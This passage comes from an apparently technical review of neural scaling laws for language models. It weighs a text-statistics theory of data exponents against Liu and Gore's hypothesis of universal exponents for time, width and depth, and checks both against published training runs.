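| Measured α_D, 5 smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured α_D, 8 smallest training sets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured α_D, 12 smallest training sets | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

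(The measured ranges are 95 per cent intervals, and the other uncertainties are standard errors.)

The predictions agree with the measurements, and no parameter was fitted to the learning curves. The measured exponents also differ between the corpora in the predicted direction. At the predicted exponents, halving the loss would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 136 times as much for WikiText.

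A more detailed test uses the loss at each context length n separately. The theory predicts that the loss curves for all n coincide after dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ. This rescaling was tested on GPT-2-style models for both corpora. On TinyStories, the curves agreed visibly less well when β was outside its measured range or γ was outside the range from 0.31 to 0.34. This is stronger evidence than the final exponents alone, because many pairs of γ and β give the same ratio but only some of them make the curves coincide.

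Cagnetta and colleagues also trained LLaMA-style models, but only on TinyStories. The data exponent was again compatible with 0.185, but the models' curves coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, and a β of 0.65 would predict a data exponent of 0.25. Since β is supposed to be a property of the text, a different best value for one architecture counts against the theory. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the limited range of data or the architecture may be responsible, and leave the question open.

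### Where the architecture comes in

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context available to it. Suppose that once a dependence at distance n becomes detectable, the error in using it falls as D^(−δ). Adding up these errors over all distances up to n* gives a total exponent of

α_D = min(δ, γ/(2β))

If δ is larger than γ/(2β), the exponent is γ/(2β), which is determined by the text. If δ is smaller, the model gains access to longer contexts faster than it learns to use them, and the exponent is δ.

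Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods, shallow networks and simple counts of word sequences to fail this condition, because each extra token of context increases the dimension of the problem these methods have to learn. They checked the condition for a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, looking at contexts of up to 12 tokens and training sets at least ten times as large as the theory requires for each context. The remaining error fell with an exponent above 0.185 in every case.

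The text should therefore determine the exponent of any network that learns fast enough within its usable context, and architectures in this class should differ only in their coefficients. This would explain why recurrent networks and transformers have similar data exponents, though Cagnetta and colleagues measured full learning curves only for transformers. They also allow that a better class of architectures may exist. On artificial grammars, convolutional networks can learn from less data than the pairwise correlations seem to require, so n* is not a strict limit.

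### The irreducible loss

The formula describes the loss above H_∞, but the fits for γ and for the measured exponents use the total loss. Including H_∞ affects both in the same way. If the loss equals the entropy at the usable context, then on log-log plots the slope of the loss against data is 1/(2β) times the slope of the entropy against context. This holds for any irreducible loss, provided that both slopes cover the same range of contexts.

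The agreement is therefore still evidence that the loss follows the usable context. But 0.185 and 0.141 are exponents of the total loss, so they aren't directly comparable with Chinchilla's 0.28 or 0.37. An irreducible loss might also explain why the measured exponent for TinyStories drifts downwards as the fit includes larger training sets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a drift anyway, because n* eventually approaches the model's maximum context length.

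### Longer texts and larger models

Other studies provide an independent check on the entropy half of the formula. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text, and in 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued from Shannon's results that γ is 1/2. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) repeated the measurement with four open language models in place of people. They used 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents, with contexts of up to about 130,000 tokens.

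They measured how much the loss falls when the context doubles, which cancels the irreducible loss. This reduction shrank as a power of the context length over three orders of magnitude, with an exponent γ between 0.27 and 0.36 for books and between 0.31 and 0.38 for scientific documents. A second method, based on the information shared by neighbouring passages, gave values about 0.06 higher. The power law in the entropy therefore extends far beyond the few tokens from which Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it, with a similar exponent.

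However, the estimate of γ depends on the model. On the same books, it was 0.29 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.36 with a 70-billion-parameter one. With β = 0.94, these values would give data exponents of 0.15 and 0.19, a gap nearly as large as the predicted difference between WikiText and TinyStories. Cagnetta and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their models on the corpus they were measuring. Their estimates of γ for TinyStories agreed across transformers, a recurrent architecture and a method that counts matching sequences.

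Measuring γ from the first few tokens of context is also risky. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares similar measurements with a theory of randomly generated grammars. In its measurements with Qwen and Llama models, the loss at first appeared to fall faster than a power law. The WikiText estimate of γ uses only this early part of the curve.

Code does not fit the formula. Lufkin and colleagues found that in Python and Rust, the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about a kilobyte before it began to shrink. In mathematical proofs written in the language Lean, the gain peaked at a few hundred bytes. A single γ describes neither pattern, so the formula gives no single exponent for either, and many language models are trained partly on code.

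None of these measurements includes β for the larger corpora, so they don't test the predicted data exponent. Extrapolating from the smaller corpora is uncertain. In Cagnetta and colleagues' largest runs, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens. With β = 0.94, a hundred thousand times as much text would extend a usable context of 30 tokens to about 14,000. But in WikiText the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the data exponent should change at larger scales even if the theory is exactly right.

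The models in these experiments also trained on the same text at least eight times, so the amount of text limited their performance. Large language models train on most of their text only once, so the number of training steps may limit them instead.

A learning curve may follow a power law even if the text does not contain one. Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law learning curves for transformers trained on random walks, which had no power-law structure. This result is compatible with the opposing view of Liu and Gore.

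## Do large language models share one set of fixed exponents?

Liu and Gore's hypothesis is that the loss of today's language models follows

L = c_t/τ^(1/3) + c_w/w + c_l/l + E

where w is the width, l is the number of layers, and τ is the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. Liu and Gore expect data and architectural details to change only the coefficients c_t, c_w and c_l. A separate mechanism explains each term, and none of them needs a power law in the data.

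The time exponent fits published training runs well. There is less evidence for the other two exponents, and small transformers trained on simplified data do not share a single width exponent.

### Softmax and the time exponent

Softmax turns a language model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model must score that token far above the rest. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a single softmax layer that learns to imitate a fixed layer of the same shape. If the trained layer's weights start small, training soon turns them in roughly the right direction, and after that they mostly grow.

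Let β be the standard deviation of the scores. If the target is almost certain of the right class, the layer still makes a sizeable error only on near-ties, where the two highest scores (divided by β) lie within about 1/β of each other. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β, so the loss is too. Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which gives

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

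The data affect the exponent only through how common near-ties are. If near-ties became rarer in proportion to the gap between the two scores, the same derivation would give an exponent of 1/2. If the gap never fell below some minimum, the exponent would be 1. An exponent of 1/3 holds for data that vary continuously and include some truly ambiguous cases. In simulations it also held with power-law inputs and extra layers, and it appeared in a small network trained on handwritten digits.

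The derivation needs β to be large but still far below the target's own value, and the output layer of a language model barely meets this condition. Liu and colleagues estimate that random scores would need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to be as predictable as text, and that the peaked regime begins at about 4.55. If β grows as τ^(1/3), it rises from the lower value to the higher one while training time increases 3.4-fold, but the loss of the Pythia models follows the 1/3 law for much longer. In Pythia, the output scores also stopped growing while the loss kept falling. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to rotation of the weights, which gave the same exponent in some simulations, but they have not derived the exponent for that case.

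Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) later moved the proposed bottleneck from the output layer to the attention heads, where a softmax sets how much each earlier token contributes. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, they show that a softmax anywhere in a model can produce the 1/3 law if it has to learn a peaked distribution. In Pythia, attention heads in the later layers were more peaked than the output layer, and late in training the scores of some heads grew with an exponent close to 1/3, while those of the output layer did not. This makes attention a better candidate for the mechanism. The match with 1/3 had seemed to support the output-layer explanation, but a softmax in either place could produce it.

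The exponent also depends on how the optimiser responds to small gradients. If the optimiser divided each gradient by its length, β would grow in proportion to τ and the loss would fall as 1/τ, changing the exponent from 1/3 to 1. The solvable model of Lavie and colleagues predicts the same change for normalised gradients. Adam also rescales gradients, but it gave 1/3 in the simulations at the best learning rate. Why Adam behaves like plain gradient descent here is an open question.

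### Superposition and the width exponent

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small network to compress a list of rarely active features into w numbers and then reconstruct the list.

In weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features, about w of them. If the k-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), the unrepresented features contribute a loss proportional to w^(−(a−1)), with the same data-dependent exponent as in the kernel models.

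In strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the error comes from interference between features. An active feature adds a false signal to another feature in proportion to the overlap of their directions. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with w perpendicular axes sum to 1, so the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/w. The squared error therefore falls as 1/w, regardless of the feature frequencies. For a = 1.2, the exponent is 1 instead of 0.2.

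The rule fails when frequencies are very uneven. Only about w²/2 directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another, so the rarest features overlap more. In the simulations, the exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), so it exceeded 1 when a was above 1.5, whereas a is about 1 for tokens in text.

This 1/w law has the same exponent as variance-limited scaling but a different cause. Variance-limited scaling in width comes from random fluctuations when width is ample. Here width is the bottleneck because too many features share too few dimensions. Under the taxonomy of Bahri and colleagues, one would expect a data-dependent exponent in this case, so strong superposition would be an exception. Repeating a width experiment with more data could distinguish the two causes, because the coefficient of a variance-limited gap usually changes with the amount of data, while the superposition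 term should stay the same once data are ample.

It is less clear whether language models are in strong superposition. Liu and colleagues produced it in their small network by changing the optimiser to push every feature's vector towards length 1, which ordinary training does not do. In four families of open-weight models, the overlaps between the output vectors of different tokens did fall roughly as 1/w. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accepts this as evidence about the output layer, but suggests the more demanding test of whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes with the width or the feature statistics.

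Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, worked out when a similar network represents all its features. With n features, of which s are active at a time on average, this happens above a critical width of about

s · ln(n/s)

up to a constant factor. Above the critical width the loss falls as 1/w. Below it, the network leaves some features out, and the loss depends only weakly on width, in a way that the data statistics determine. Uneven frequencies raise the critical width.

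Nobody knows n or s for a language model. With a million features and 100 active at a time, the critical width would be about 900. With 1,000 active, it would be about 6,900, which exceeds the width of the widest Pythia model (5,120). The formula therefore does not establish that existing models are in the regime where the exponent is 1.

### Similar layers and the depth exponent

Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to a running vector called the hidden state. If l layers all perform roughly the same function and the network in effect averages their outputs, independent errors partly cancel and the squared error falls as 1/l. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that language models use most of their layers this way.

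They compared this with a picture in which the layers are small steps along a smooth path. In a network with l layers, each layer's error is then about 1/l², and independent errors add up to about l^(−3/2), so the loss falls as l^(−3). They trained students of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When the teacher's layers were all different, the depth exponent was about 1. When they were identical, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose to 3 by the end of training.

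In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers changed the hidden state by similarly small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens. Across the Pythia family, these angles shrank roughly as 1/l, and successive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions. This fits averaging better than a smooth path. But the students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 when the targets were peaked, because peaked targets slow training and those students had not converged. An exponent of 1 in a language model could therefore result from unfinished training, in which case it should rise with longer training.

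Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, suggest why the layers end up alike. Their models were given labelled examples and had to predict the average label of the two examples most similar to a new input. With softmax attention, the loss above its plateau fell roughly as 1/l, where l is depth, for every data spectrum they tried. Without softmax, the loss levelled off within two layers. On the easier task of copying a single label, one softmax layer was enough, so there was no depth law. Models without softmax followed a power law on that task, but it depended on the data.

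Part of this result follows from the design of Peng and colleagues' main model, whose output is exactly an average of l separate predictions. The squared error of any such average splits into a shared part and a part divided by l. The experiment also showed that both parts settle to constants as the model gets deeper. Peng and colleagues saw signs of the same law in architectures closer to a standard transformer.

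### From width and depth to parameters and compute

A transformer has about 12w²l parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the sum c_w/w + c_l/l is smallest when

w/l = c_w/(2c_l)

At this shape the width term is twice the depth term, so width and depth grow in proportion. N therefore grows as w³, and the loss due to model size falls as N^(−1/3).

If the learning rate and batch size stay the same, a single pass over the data makes D proportional to τ, and the time term becomes c_D/D^(1/3). Compute is about 6ND. With equal exponents for model size and data, the best plan increases both as C^(1/2), and

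L − E ∝ C^(−1/6)

Halving the reducible loss then takes 8 times the parameters and 8 times the data, which is 64 times the compute. If Liu and Gore are right, no choice of data or model shape can reduce that factor, though better coefficients would lower the compute needed for any given loss.

The best ratio of width to depth is hard to find in experiments because the loss changes little near the minimum. With the coefficients fitted to Chinchilla, the best ratio is 64, and any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports different exponents, with the best width and the best depth scaling at different rates.

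### Fits to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three public sets of training runs. They fixed the exponents for their main results and let them vary as a check.

| Runs | Points fitted | Points left out | Exponents when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, training time | 8 models, up to 12 checkpoints each | First one or two checkpoints | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 (4 models) |
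| Pythia, width and depth | 6 models | 2 smallest models | None reported |
| Chinchilla | 235 runs | 10 runs with the least data | Width: 0.87 ± 0.06; depth: 0.97 ± 0.20; data: 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 runs | 80 runs with the highest loss | Parameters: 0.30 ± 0.01; data: 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The time law for Pythia is the most convincing result. With a separate constant subtracted for each model, the curves for models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters fell on one line, with almost the same coefficient. The exponent therefore hardly depends on model size. But all eight models trained on the same text with the same batch size and number of steps, so we can't tell from them whether the exponent depends on the data.

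The width and depth terms for Pythia come from fitting three coefficients to data from six models. Across these models, width ranges only from 1,024 to 5,120 and depth from 16 to 36 layers. Liu and Gore acknowledge that this limited range makes the evidence for width and depth weaker than for time.

Chinchilla has more runs and a wider range of model shapes. Its data exponent is consistent with 1/3 and its depth exponent with 1, though the uncertainty in the depth exponent is large. The width exponent is about two standard errors below 1. An earlier fit by Liu and colleagues, to about 200 of the same runs, gave 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, so the choice of runs and fitting details changes these values by more than some of the quoted errors.

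In Farseer, width and depth grow in strict proportion, so no fit can separate their effects. Liu and Gore's parameter exponent of 0.30 is three standard errors below 1/3. Their data exponent of 0.349 is a bigger concern, because Videau and colleagues got 0.24 when they fitted the same kind of formula to this grid. Liu and Gore also dropped a fifth of the runs as undertrained, and chose how many to drop by minimising the uncertainty of a fit with the exponents already fixed at 1/3. This rule favours runs that suit the hypothesis, so the free exponents they then fitted to the remaining runs are only a weak check.

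The compute law has a similar problem. Liu and Gore grouped runs with similar compute and located the best model size in each group, finding that it grew as C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer. The losses at those points fitted C^(−1/6) very closely. But they found the points using curves with exponents fixed at 1/3, and they also fixed the loss exponent at −1/6 rather than estimating it from the data.

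The coefficients, which matter most in practice under this hypothesis, are also hard to estimate precisely. The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, where c_N is the coefficient of the N^(−1/3) term, and the cube magnifies small errors. For Chinchilla, a fit with separate width and depth terms gives 36 tokens per parameter and a fit with a single term for model size gives 24, although their values of c_N differ by only 14 per cent.

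### Random walks and simplified language

All three sets of runs used transformers trained on ordinary text. A test of universality should also vary the data. Barkeshli and colleagues did this by training two-layer transformers on their random walks, which contain no power law, and on a series of simplified languages of increasing complexity. The simplest language reproduces only the frequencies of token pairs in web text, and the next two consist of text generated by transformers with one and two layers.

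The table's width column is a rough conversion. Depth was fixed, but N includes the embedding parameters, so it grows somewhere between w and w², depending on the vocabulary size and the width.

| Training data | Exponent in N | Approximate exponent in width | Exponent in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 1.3 to 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Random walk, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 0.68 |
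| Token pairs | 0.98 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Web text, µP | 0.50 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Web text, standard parametrisation | 0.35 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.51 |

The random-walk results give the hypothesis some support. On the larger graph, a power law fitted the losses better than an exponential did, with a squared error 7 times smaller for scaling with model size and 24 times smaller for scaling with data. Theories in which every power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data can't easily explain this result. Barkeshli and colleagues leave open whether power laws develop inside the network during training.

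The measured exponents are evidence against the hypothesis. At a fixed depth, it predicts an exponent of 1 in width for any data in the class. The measured values are above 1 for the random walks and below 1 for text, and they fall as the data become more like natural language. The parametrisation may also affect the exponent, although the two web-text experiments differed in context length and batch size as well as parametrisation.

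The data exponent varies less. It stays between 0.41 and 0.55 from token pairs to real text, which is some evidence for a nearly universal exponent, but one closer to 1/2 than to 1/3. The difference between data size D and training time τ doesn't obviously explain the gap from 1/3, because Liu and Gore expect tuning to make D grow slightly faster than τ, which would push the data exponent below 1/3.

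Liu and Gore could reply that their formula describes large, well-trained models, while these models have two layers and widths as small as 64. Some of the targets may also be too flat for the softmax mechanism. Barkeshli and colleagues put the entropy at about 5.4 for the token-pair data and about 3.2 for web text, so the next token is much less certain in the token-pair data. In the µP experiments, the data exponent falls towards 1/3 as the targets become more peaked, reaching 0.36 for a four-layer model on web text, but the individual exponents scatter by 0.05 to 0.09.

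### Early and late training

The text-statistics theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts data exponents of 0.14 for WikiText and 0.19 for TinyStories, and trained models matched both. Liu and Gore suggest that such values occur early in training, when the output probabilities are still fairly flat, softmax is nearly linear, and the data can determine the loss exponent. In their account, the loss follows the 1/3 law once the probabilities become peaked.

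This explanation is plausible for a single training run, but it doesn't describe the experiments in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, where each point on the learning curve is a separate model trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. The curve shows what a model can extract from that text, not how far an optimiser has got after a few steps.

The order of the two stages is also a problem. If limited text and limited training time each add their own error, the error with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. If the two errors start out equal and fall as D^(−0.16) and D^(−1/3), the first is more than three times as large as the second after a thousandfold increase in data. The steeper law could take over late only if the limit set by the text weakened or disappeared at large scale.

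These exponents may conflict less than they seem to, because 0.14 and 0.19 describe the total loss and 1/3 describes only the reducible part. If the reducible loss has an exponent of 1/3, the total loss appears to have an exponent of 0.19 when about 55 per cent of it is reducible, and 0.14 when about 42 per cent is. Differences in irreducible loss could then explain why the two corpora give different exponents, without any change of regime.

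The two theories also differ on what more training on the same text can achieve. Liu and Gore argue that the number of optimisation steps limits pretraining, so reusing good text should keep lowering the loss. In the text-statistics theory, the limit depends on the amount of distinct text. One could test both by training on several amounts of WikiText and TinyStories, once with a single pass and once with repeated passes until more stop helping, and fitting the irreducible loss each time. If the single-pass runs gave an exponent of 1/3 on both corpora and the repeated runs gave a different exponent for each corpus, both theories could be right, with optimisation steps limiting the single-pass runs and distinct text limiting the repeated ones.
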